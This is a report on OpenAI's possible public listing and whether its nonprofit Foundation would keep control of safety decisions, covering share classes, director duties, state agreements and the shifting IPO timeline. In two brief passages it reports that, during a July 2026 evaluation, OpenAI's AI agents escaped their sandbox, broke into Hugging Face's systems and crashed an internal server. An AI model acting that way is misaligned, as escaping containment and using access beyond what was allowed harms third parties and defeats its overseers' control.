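# A public listing of OpenAI and what it would mean for nonprofit control

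## OpenAI's ownership and what going public involves

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people can) benefits all of humanity. Most of its activity now takes place inside a for-profit company that a charity still controls. On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. It was valued at $852 billion at the time (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI has not set a date for the offering. In August, its chief financial officer told staff that it would be a public company in 2027, if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming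 by 2027*, 2026). A month later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

In 2025 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety. A public listing would add many stockholders with a financial interest in those decisions.

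### Who owns the company and who controls it

OpenAI's present ownership structure dates from October 28, 2025, when it completed its recapitalization. Until then, investors in the for-profit arm, which OpenAI had set up in 2019, were entitled only to a capped share of its profits. Anything above 100 times the value of their original holding would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In the recapitalization, OpenAI removed the caps, turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation (PBC) named OpenAI Group PBC, gave all the owners ordinary shares in it, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation.

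After this, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group. The board's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), valued that stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft, the main outside investor, held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The whole company was then worth about $500 billion.

Those percentages are from one day in October 2025. In a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2025) gave Microsoft's stake as 32.5% before the effect of recent funding rounds, so sales of new shares had already reduced it by more than five percentage points. Every later sale of new shares reduces the percentage held by all existing holders, including the Foundation. However, the Foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than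 tenfold after 15 years. When Transformer examined the deal, OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the Foundation could receive through the warrant.

An owner's economic stake is its share of a company's value. In most companies the economic stake and the power to choose directors go together, because each ordinary share carries one vote, but they can be separated. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and has 100 ordinary shares. A charity owns 25 of them, plus one special share that has no claim on profits but carries the sole right to appoint the board. The charity would receive $2.5 million of a $10 million dividend, and $25 million if someone bought the whole company at its current value. The other owners' combined economic stake is three times as large, but they cannot appoint any directors. If they dislike how the directors run the company, they can try to change the directors'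 minds or sell their shares.

If the company then sells 25 new shares to outsiders, the charity owns 25 of 125 shares. Its economic stake drops to 20%, but it still appoints every director. It could sell all its ordinary shares and keep that power. It could also give up the special share while keeping its economic stake.

The Foundation alone holds OpenAI Group's Class N stock, a special class of shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them, for as long as it keeps that stock. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation did, but it appoints no directors.

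Investors are used to a milder version of this. Many founders take their companies public with two classes of stock and keep the class with more votes per share, which lets them control the company without owning most of it. These shares generally turn into ordinary ones when the founder sells them, according to *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a guide to IPOs by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The staff warn that two-class structures can make it difficult or impossible for public shareholders to influence the company. The Foundation's right goes further than extra votes, because the other shareholders do not elect directors at all.

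How independent this oversight is depends on who sits on the two boards. At the recapitalization the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Transformer described the two boards as virtually identical and the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. OpenAI's agreements with the two states required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. Even with that change, most of the Foundation directors, who can dismiss the company's directors, also sit on the company's board.

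### What the directors owe, and to whom

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation work for the stockholders' financial benefit. They may consider employees, customers or the wider public only insofar as doing so serves that benefit, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). A PBC is also a for-profit company, but under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and one or more public benefits named in its charter. OpenAI Group's named benefit is the Foundation's mission.

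The duty to "balance" gives directors wide discretion. The law treats a director as having met it if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under that standard, a board could put safety well ahead of profit or well behind it. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court, which is the state's business court, first ruled on the duties of a PBC's directors on July 29, 2026. Lawyers therefore have little precedent to go on.

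The public also cannot enforce the balance, because the statute gives the people a PBC is meant to benefit no claim against its directors. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares. At a valuation of $852 billion, 2% of OpenAI Group is about $17 billion, which very few holders could reach. A listing would lower the threshold to 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less, and a great many investment funds could meet that. More stockholders could then sue, whether they think the board has given too little weight to the mission or to profit.

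The Foundation's directors are under a stricter rule. A charity has no stockholders, so there is no private financial interest for them to consider. Under the California agreement, they owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and its public beneficiaries, and must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission". Because the beneficiaries are all of humanity and cannot practically appear in court, Delaware law has the state's attorney general represent them, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains. A person who sits on both of OpenAI's boards therefore considers stockholders' financial interests when acting for the company but must disregard them when acting for the Foundation. The California agreement requires such people to take annual training on the difference.

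The balancing rule does not apply to safety and security issues, on which the company's directors, too, must consider only the mission. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, can require OpenAI to take safety measures, including halting the release of a model.

### How an initial public offering works

A US company must register any sale of its shares with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. Private companies raise money under these exemptions. To sell shares to the general public, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, where the company describes itself, its finances and the terms of the offering to potential buyers.

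Companies usually submit the first draft of their registration statement confidentially. Congress allowed this in 2012 for smaller "emerging growth" companies, and in 2017 the SEC's staff extended it to all companies planning an IPO, according to the law firm Fried Frank (2025). A company can then go through the SEC's review, and decide against listing, before competitors and reporters see its accounts. OpenAI's June 2026 filing is a confidential draft of this kind and does not commit the company to going public.

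SEC staff then review the draft for gaps, unclear passages and breaches of the disclosure rules, and the company revises it in response to their comments. The staff do not judge whether the company is a good investment or well governed, and the company and the others who prepared the document remain responsible for its accuracy. A structure like OpenAI's would therefore pass this stage if the prospectus described it properly. The staff's comment letters become public too, no sooner than 20 business days after the SEC has cleared the offering.

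If the company decides to go ahead, it must publish the registration statement and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, when executives pitch the shares to large investors. (The SEC set the same condition in September 2026 when it opened confidential review to issuers of asset-backed securities, according to Deloitte's *SEC Extends Draft Registration Statement Accommodations to Certain Issuers of Asset-Backed Securities* (2026).) Outsiders learn most of the facts from this publication. The public S-1 contains audited accounts, which cover three years except for smaller companies, along with the risks that management considers serious and how the company plans to use the money it raises. A section on capital stock describes the rights attached to each class of share, and buyers of OpenAI's ordinary shares would learn there who appoints the board.

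The underwriters, the investment banks that manage the sale, ask large clients how many shares they would buy and at what price. The company sets the final price at the end of the process, with the banks' advice, once the SEC has declared the registration statement effective. Most of the shares usually go to mutual funds, pension funds, hedge funds and wealthy individuals. In most large IPOs the company sells only new shares and keeps the proceeds, so every earlier owner ends up with a smaller percentage of the company. Sometimes existing owners also sell some of their shares and keep the money from those sales.

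Before trading starts, founders, employees and early investors typically sign a lock-up agreement, promising not to sell their shares for a set period, commonly 180 days. The shares traded on the first day are therefore mostly those sold in the offering, and most individual investors get their first chance to buy that day. High demand for a limited supply of shares can push the price up steeply, and the price can fall when the lock-up ends and many more shares come onto the market. Employees and investors other than Microsoft held nearly half of OpenAI in October 2025. If they sign the usual lock-up, much of the turnover in ownership could come about six months after the listing.

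From then on the company files quarterly reports on Form 10-Q and annual reports on Form 10-K. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described this as a proposal in late November. Another SEC proposal would give newly listed companies of any size at least five years of lighter disclosure rules, according to Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting*. If the SEC adopts both before OpenAI lists, the public will learn less about the company, and less often, than it would under the present rules.

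### What changes on the first day

A private company has considerable control over who owns it, and OpenAI has been able to choose investors who knew about the Foundation and accepted it. After a listing, anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares, including people who have never heard of the Foundation and funds that would like it gone.

A public listing would also make the share price visible continuously while the market is open. OpenAI's value rose from about $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion by the following June, but outsiders saw the rise only when a funding round or share sale set a new price. If the company were public, news of a postponed model would affect the share price within minutes, and every employee with shares could work out how much the postponement had cost them.

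Fraud rules already cover private share sales, but a listed company must also report to the public on a continuing basis, and investors who believe it misled them can sue.

A PBC remains a PBC when it goes public. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade publicly or plan to soon. Going public also doesn't by itself remove the Foundation's right to appoint directors.

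Suppose that, a year after listing, the SSC wants to hold back a finished model for three months. The share price drops that afternoon. Staff see their savings shrink, some funds call for a new chief executive, and the company may have to explain the delay in a public filing, which anyone can compare with its earlier statements. The price drop might make the committee hesitate next time, and the filing might make it harder for managers to overrule the committee quietly. Or neither might matter much, because the Foundation holds the Class N stock and still appoints every director. The question is which of the changes that come with a listing would weaken, strengthen or leave unchanged a charity's control over safety decisions.

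## What OpenAI has filed and said about going public

OpenAI's formal statement about a listing is two short paragraphs. The rest of the record is executives' remarks in interviews and at conferences, and press reports based on leaked messages or unnamed people. Altman has said on the record that OpenAI is waiting because of safety. Most of the evidence for other reasons comes from anonymous sources, though some of it is more specific.

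### The road to the June filing

Altman first publicly raised the idea of going public in October 2025, when OpenAI completed its recapitalization. According to O'Brien, he called an IPO the "most likely path" because of the company's size and need for vast amounts of capital. The same week, Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported that OpenAI was preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, about twice its value at the time.

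OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Associated Press in an April 2026 interview that she wanted the company to be ready to go public, but she gave no date. She offered two reasons for listing. Public markets are much larger than private ones, which matters to a company that sees computing power as a competitive advantage. A listing also gives a company credibility, because outsiders check its balance sheet and the SEC oversees it.

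Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued to remove Altman and unravel OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. A victory for Musk could have undone the company whose shares OpenAI hoped to sell. In May a federal jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. O'Brien describes this as clearing the way for an IPO, and the dismissal did remove the most direct legal threat to the new structure. However, the jury's finding was about when Musk sued, so investors still have no ruling that the conversion was proper.

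OpenAI published its formal statement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), on June 8, a week after Anthropic disclosed that it was moving toward an IPO. OpenAI said it was announcing the filing because it expected the news to leak. It said it had not decided on timing, and that a listing might be some way off because some things it wanted to do, which it did not name, were "likely easier as a private company". Filing early gave it the option of going public sooner.

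The second paragraph is a notice under the SEC's Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering without the announcement legally counting as an offer to sell shares. The rule limits such a notice to a few basic facts, so a short notice is normal. Those facts can include the amount and main terms of the shares, but OpenAI gave neither.

At about the same time, Altman told staff on Slack to expect an IPO within the next year, according to a report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). He also gave a reason to wait that was missing from the public statement, which was that AI systems might become able to create better AI systems (recursive self-improvement). The faster that seemed likely to happen, he wrote, "the more it could be advantageous to delay an IPO", because the world might change in surprising ways and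 there might be good reasons to be private while it did. A spokesperson declined to comment. This account comes from a leak, not a company statement, but it quotes Altman at length.

### How the date moved to 2027

On June 25 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning toward going public in 2027. One of the main considerations, according to Ma, was the stock market debut of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, which had raised $85 billion. SpaceX's shares jumped at first, taking its value to $1.8 trillion, and then quickly tumbled.

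More reports followed within days, collected in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might list as late as 2027, possibly after Anthropic. Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier debut at a lower price and was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. CNBC reported that the company had neither set a date nor held pre-IPO meetings with investors. Shares in SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13%, and shares in Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs slipped too. News about OpenAI's plans already moves public markets because some of its backers are publicly traded.

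On August 19, CNBC reported that Friar had told staff OpenAI would list in 2027, if not sooner, citing two people familiar with her remarks. An earlier listing would depend on the business continuing to grow fast. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, Friar played down the listing as "a milestone, another fundraise". She also said that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it flexibility over timing.

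### Altman's safety reason for waiting

On September 11, Altman gave an interview to Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of *Fortune*. Earlier that week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. OpenAI had also had a serious incident in July, when an AI system escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, during an evaluation and got into another company's system. Altman called this OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

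He said that now "would be an ill-advised moment to go public", "given everything happening with safety", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. When Shontell pressed him on the year, he answered "not 2026". He said OpenAI had a lot to do to meet the coming demands of safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and to work out how industry and governments could cooperate. It would list when the business was ready and the moment was right for society. He was happy to delay because "society needs to contend with these models at each level of capability".

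Altman then connected the delay to OpenAI's governance. He said the company had put up with its "incredibly complicated structure" for so long because of moments like this one. To fulfill its mission, he said, it had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders." He also told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development.

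If the structure already lets OpenAI act against its shareholders' interests, and the Foundation still appoints the directors after a listing, then safety alone would be a weak reason to stay private. Yet Altman's wish to wait suggests that he expects a listing to make decisions against shareholders' interests harder. He may also have been thinking of the time an offering takes from executives, or of the difficulty of writing an accurate prospectus in the middle of a crisis. Within about three months, OpenAI or its chief executive suggested three times that being public would make some things harder, in the June statement, the Slack message and the September remarks, but only the September remarks named safety as the reason.

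Altman didn't say how either of his conditions, the readiness of the business and the moment in society, would be measured. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI has met them when it sets a date.

### The autumn funding round

Meanwhile, OpenAI went back to private investors. In late September, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion (Rao, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*, 2026). By October 25, the proposed valuation was down to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue leading the round. Sources called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO (Dina, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI cut the amount to at most $20 billion after some investors had reduced their allocations. Reports put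 the sum secured at about $11 billion (HedgeCo, *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, 2026).

On November 4, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a *Wall Street Journal* conference he believed the company would be ready for an IPO in 2027. Asked whether it could list that year, he said yes. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that OpenAI wanted the new funding partly as a cushion in case the listing was delayed again.

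In the latest report, on December 1, the *Financial Times* cited six people familiar with the negotiations, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). The newspaper reported that OpenAI had extended the deadline for investors to join its $20 billion funding round and now planned to list in the first half of 2027. One financial adviser told it that no wealthy clients had shown interest, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026).

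The December report of an IPO in the first half of 2027 mostly narrows the window Altman had already given. He ruled out 2026 in September, and the first half of 2027 is at or near the end of the one-year range he gave staff in June. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) instead presents the date as a shift from an expected 2026 listing.

| Date | Who | Listing date given | Reason or condition given | Kind of evidence |
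|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman | None | Need for capital, as a reason to list | On-record remark |
| June 8, 2026 | OpenAI | Undecided | Some things are easier for a private company | Company statement |
| June 10 | Altman, to staff | Within a year | Rapid self-improvement of AI would favor waiting | Leaked message |
| Late June | Several news outlets | Possibly 2027 | $1 trillion valuation; SpaceX's share price | Press reports |
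| August 19 | Friar, to staff | 2027 or sooner | Sooner if growth stays fast | Anonymous report |
| September 11 | Altman | Not 2026 | Safety, society and business readiness | On-record remark |
| November 4 | Brockman | 2027 | None | On-record remark |
| December 1 | *Financial Times* | First half of 2027 | None | Anonymous report |

### Other explanations for the delay

*OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes Altman's interview as the first on-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) notes that the listing date had already been 2027 for months, while the explanation changed from valuation to readiness to safety. Stan adds that this does not make the safety explanation untrue. Altman's Slack message also gives that explanation some support, because he connected a delay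 to the pace of AI progress about two weeks before the reports about valuation. But the message was about keeping options open in a fast-changing world, and its public parts do not mention preventing harm.

In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) wonders whether it is easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present concerns. Garfinkle has no inside evidence about motive, and the commercial explanations are easier to examine.

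The reports that Altman turned down a lower price are the most direct evidence for any of these explanations. By late October private investors were buying in at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, more than the $1 trillion he reportedly wanted, and OpenAI still did not bring the listing forward. This is only weak evidence against price as the whole explanation, because a price negotiated with a few investors does not show what the public would pay, and OpenAI struggled to find enough buyers even at that price. When Anthropic went public in November, it was worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price, well below the $2 trillion first expected, according to Faisal. A company holding out for a high valuation might well have kept waiting.

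Friar reportedly made an earlier listing date conditional on growth. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026, according to Radar Digital. If its managers believe that forecast, they have an ordinary financial reason to wait to sell shares until more of the growth shows in the accounts. Third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, nearly triple that of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

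OpenAI's losses are large, but their effect on the timing of a listing is less clear. The *Financial Times* put the third-quarter operating loss at about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares. EconoTimes gives an adjusted figure of $10.9 billion, based on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Losses like these could make a company reluctant to publish its accounts, but they also make it need money, which is a reason to list. The Information reported that OpenAI could use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. That $85 billion total is less than the $122 billion that investors committed in March, which supports Friar's claim that OpenAI can choose when to list, provided that investors deliver what they promised.

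Of the possible reasons for OpenAI's postponed listing, Anthropic's lead in revenue explains the least. In the second quarter, Anthropic made a small operating profit and its sales passed OpenAI's for the first time. Friar felt the need to tell staff that "we are running our own race", which shows unease inside OpenAI but not that the company postponed its listing because of Anthropic. Kitson's account of the funding round suggests that the rivalry made OpenAI hurry. OpenAI wanted to close the round before Anthropic listed, but Anthropic listed first, on November 19.

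These explanations could all be true. A company that expects a higher price later and has enough private money for now gives up little by waiting for safety reasons. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would act if a safety decision were expensive. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had set a date, had buyers at a price it liked, and still postponed for safety reasons.

### What the filing leaves open

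OpenAI can still withdraw the confidential draft or leave it unused. If it goes ahead, it will have to update the draft considerably. An offering in spring 2027 would need audited accounts for 2026, which the June 2026 draft cannot contain.

OpenAI has not announced an exchange, the number of shares it would sell or the amount it hopes to raise. The public does not know whether existing owners, including the Foundation, would sell shares in the offering, or whether there would be more than one class of ordinary shares. OpenAI named no underwriting banks in the June statement, but Rule 135 does not allow a company to name them in such a notice.

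The most important unknown for nonprofit control is whether the Class N stock would keep all its present rights after a listing. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO, Following Anthropic’s Move Toward Public Markets* (2026) calls the structure, with its special governance rights for the nonprofit, central to OpenAI's investment story, but that describes the company as it is now. OpenAI did not mention the Class N stock in its June statement, and it did not come up in Friar's reported remarks to staff or Brockman's in November. Altman defended the "complicated structure" in September but did not promise to keep every part of it.

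The public S-1 will show what happens to the Class N stock. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, it must publish the S-1 by about early June. Until then, outsiders have to rely on the company's charter and its agreements with California and Delaware.

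## What OpenAI's charter and its agreements with two states would carry into a listing

The Foundation's control of OpenAI rests on OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation (its charter) and on two restructuring agreements from October 2025: a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware with largely the same conditions. The California memorandum does not mention a public offering, either as something OpenAI must report or as an event that ends its obligations. Under paragraph 27, the memorandum lasts until both parties agree in writing to end it.

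The parties to the memorandum are the California Attorney General and the Foundation. OpenAI Group is not a party, so the memorandum's promises about what the company will do are promises by the Foundation. The Foundation can keep them only as long as it controls the company.

### The power to appoint directors

In an IPO the company would sell ordinary shares, and the Foundation would keep its Class N stock. Under paragraph 2, that stock gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint directors. Public shareholders could not remove this right by a vote of their own, because paragraph 7 requires the Foundation's written approval for any charter or bylaw change that would particularly hurt the Class N holder.

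However, the Foundation could give up the stock. Paragraph 2 leaves that decision to its board and sets no conditions. Suppose the underwriters told OpenAI that investors would pay 10% more for shares that came with a vote on who sits on its board. Paragraph 5 requires the Foundation's directors to act in support of the mission, so they could agree only if they believed giving up the stock served it. They might argue that the extra money would pay for safety research.

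The Attorney General could contest that argument in court, and would probably hear of the plan in advance, because paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The memorandum doesn't define "change of control", but giving up the right to choose every director would fit most meanings of the phrase.

### Which steps in an offering need approval or notice

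Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval to amend its corporate governance guidelines, amend the charter's article on public benefit, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, issue or create stock that carries a vote on directors (with an exception), or change the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly disadvantages the Class N holder.

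The notice rule in paragraph 19 is narrower and covers a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California. Delaware has the same right to notice, except for a headquarters move, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and AI policy advocates that campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan.

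Neither list includes selling shares. If OpenAI sold only shares with no vote on directors, and changed nothing else, it would not need the Foundation's approval under paragraph 7, and California would have no right to be notified. But companies usually make other changes when they go public, and the table applies the wording of the two paragraphs to some of them.

| Step OpenAI might take | Foundation's written approval needed? | 21 days' notice to California needed? |
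|---|---|---|
| Sell new shares with no vote on directors | No | No |
| Sell Class B shares to the public | Yes, if Class B votes on directors | No |
| Issue Class B shares to buy another company | No | No |
| Create a new class that votes on directors | Yes | Yes, if the Foundation loses its sole right to appoint |
| Change the mission | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the safety clause | Yes | Unclear |
| Make it easier for stockholders to remove directors | Arguable | Arguable |
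| Give up the Class N stock | The Foundation's own decision | Probably |

Class B stock is the hardest part to interpret because the memorandum doesn't explain what it is. Under paragraph 7, the rule on stock that votes on directors doesn't apply to issuing Class B in an acquisition "or similar transaction", or to authorizing more of it. This exemption would be pointless unless Class B had, or might one day have, some vote on directors, yet the Foundation alone appoints them. Perhaps Class B holders can vote to remove directors, or would elect the board if the Foundation gave up its Class N stock.

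The exemption probably does not cover selling Class B shares for cash in an IPO, which is not much like an acquisition. It could matter more after the listing, when having a market price would make it easy for OpenAI to pay for acquisitions with its shares. OpenAI could do this repeatedly with Class B shares without asking the Foundation.

Companies also commonly adopt a new charter when they list, partly to convert their preferred shares into ordinary ones. OpenAI Group's present charter authorizes about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares, and includes some restrictions on ownership, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. If enough of those shares are still unissued, OpenAI could hold an IPO without amending the charter. If it rewrites the charter, its lawyers will have to judge whether each change would "disproportionately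 and adversely" affect the Class N holder. OpenAI needs no approval for a change if they decide it would not and it falls under none of the other headings. Not For Private Gain has asked the Foundation to publish its written approval if the IPO involves any of the six actions.

California has a right to notice of a change but cannot veto it. The Attorney General can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, demand more information, and treat an incomplete notice as not yet filed. To stop a change, the office would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. Both states reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

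The two states' attorneys general have persuaded OpenAI before. It first planned to remove the nonprofit from any oversight of the business, and the Delaware Department of Justice credits the attorneys general with getting it to change course. This is the department's account of its own work, but OpenAI did abandon the plan. OpenAI needed the states not to object to that restructuring, but it would need nothing from them for a plain sale of shares.

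### The power to remove directors

The agreements give the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. Stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which cites Article V of the charter. Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview from November 2025, host Rob Wiblin described the same two-thirds rule, and his guest, the commercial litigator Tyler Whitmer, called the Foundation's right to fire directors "non-exclusive". The interview is not independent confirmation, because it drew on the coalition's statement, which Whitmer co-wrote.

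If each share has one vote on removal, the Foundation can block a removal by itself only if it owns more than a third of the shares. At the recapitalization it owned 26%, so it would have needed allies holding just over 7%, which Microsoft alone could have supplied. If the Foundation's stake fell to 20%, it would need allies holding just over 13%. Removal would then require the votes of 83% of all other stock, down from 90%.

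A listing would therefore make it easier to remove a director to the extent that new shares shrink the Foundation's percentage. It would also spread the shares among many more people, and small shareholders often don't vote. Their unvoted shares would make removal harder if the charter requires two-thirds of all shares, but would have no effect if it requires two-thirds of the votes cast. The coalition doesn't specify which threshold applies.

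Stockholders who removed a director could not choose the replacement, since only the Foundation can appoint one. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors a year, and the Foundation could fill each seat with someone who held the same views. Stockholders could therefore punish directors but not take over the board. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that they would use the removal power against directors they thought too focused on the mission. Directors who value their seats might vote differently just because the power exists.

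OpenAI might also lower the two-thirds threshold in a new charter for the IPO. The Foundation could argue that this hurts it as the Class N holder, because stockholders could undo its appointments more easily. OpenAI Group could reply that the Foundation's own right to appoint and remove directors would not change. The wording of paragraph 7 supports either argument.

### Where the safety clause begins and ends

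Paragraph 8 requires the charter to include the safety clause, under which OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain places the clause in Article III, the article on public benefit. Paragraph 7 bars OpenAI Group from amending any provision of that article without the Foundation's written approval, so its board and public shareholders could not delete the clause by themselves.

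If the Foundation agreed to delete the safety clause, California might not get 21 days' notice, because the notice rule covers changes to the mission and to the Class N rights but doesn't mention that clause. Deleting it would still contradict paragraph 8, and the Attorney General could go to court over that.

The clause gives no weight to stockholders' financial interests, so its effect depends heavily on what counts as a safety issue. The memorandum contains no general definition, and Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

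The clause explicitly covers every decision that SSC members make in that role. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the committee can arguably decide its own remit. If so, it could bring a question under the safety clause by taking it up. Managers might prefer a narrower reading, in which a model that helps attackers break into computers raises a safety issue but one that puts many people out of work does not. The coalition regrets that the clause doesn't explicitly extend to lobbying, and it wants to know whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

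In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, a serious incident that shows why the boundary matters. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff responding to the problem traced the agents' odd behavior to one of the company's own tests but did not think they needed to stop the test. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

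These decisions concerned internal tests, whereas the memorandum explicitly gives the SSC the power to halt a release. However, paragraph 9 also gives the committee oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", which ought to include tests of a model still in development. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings.

A listing would leave the clause's wording unchanged but give managers more reason to argue that a costly decision falls outside it, because stockholders' financial interests count only in decisions the clause does not cover.

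### The committee's powers and the people who hold them

The SSC's authority comes from two documents that OpenAI has not published. One is a written consent by the nonprofit's board, dated September 15, 2024, that sets out the committee's powers. The other is a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. Paragraph 9 requires this contract to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the SSC can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested delays twice.

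A listing puts the contract in more doubt than any other part of the arrangement. Many of the contractual rights that investors hold in a private company end automatically when it goes public. The SSC's contract may have no term that ends its rights this way, and such a term would fit badly with paragraph 11, under which the SSC "has and will continue to have" its authority. The public cannot check whether the contract has one, but California's Attorney General can, because OpenAI must promptly provide the contract and any material amendment to it.

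The committee also needs staff. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation had not appointed a chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

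The Foundation can demand more support than it currently seems to have. Paragraph 13 requires OpenAI Group to provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. After a listing, public shareholders would bear part of that cost, but they could not end the arrangement, because OpenAI Group can't terminate the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

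Both boards have grown since the recapitalization. In July 2026, the chief executives of two banks that are OpenAI customers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their appointment to the possible listing. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten Foundation directors at that point had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

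Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director serving only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met this requirement on September 9 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, in which critics review the company's first year under the agreements. The *Report Card* calls this the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

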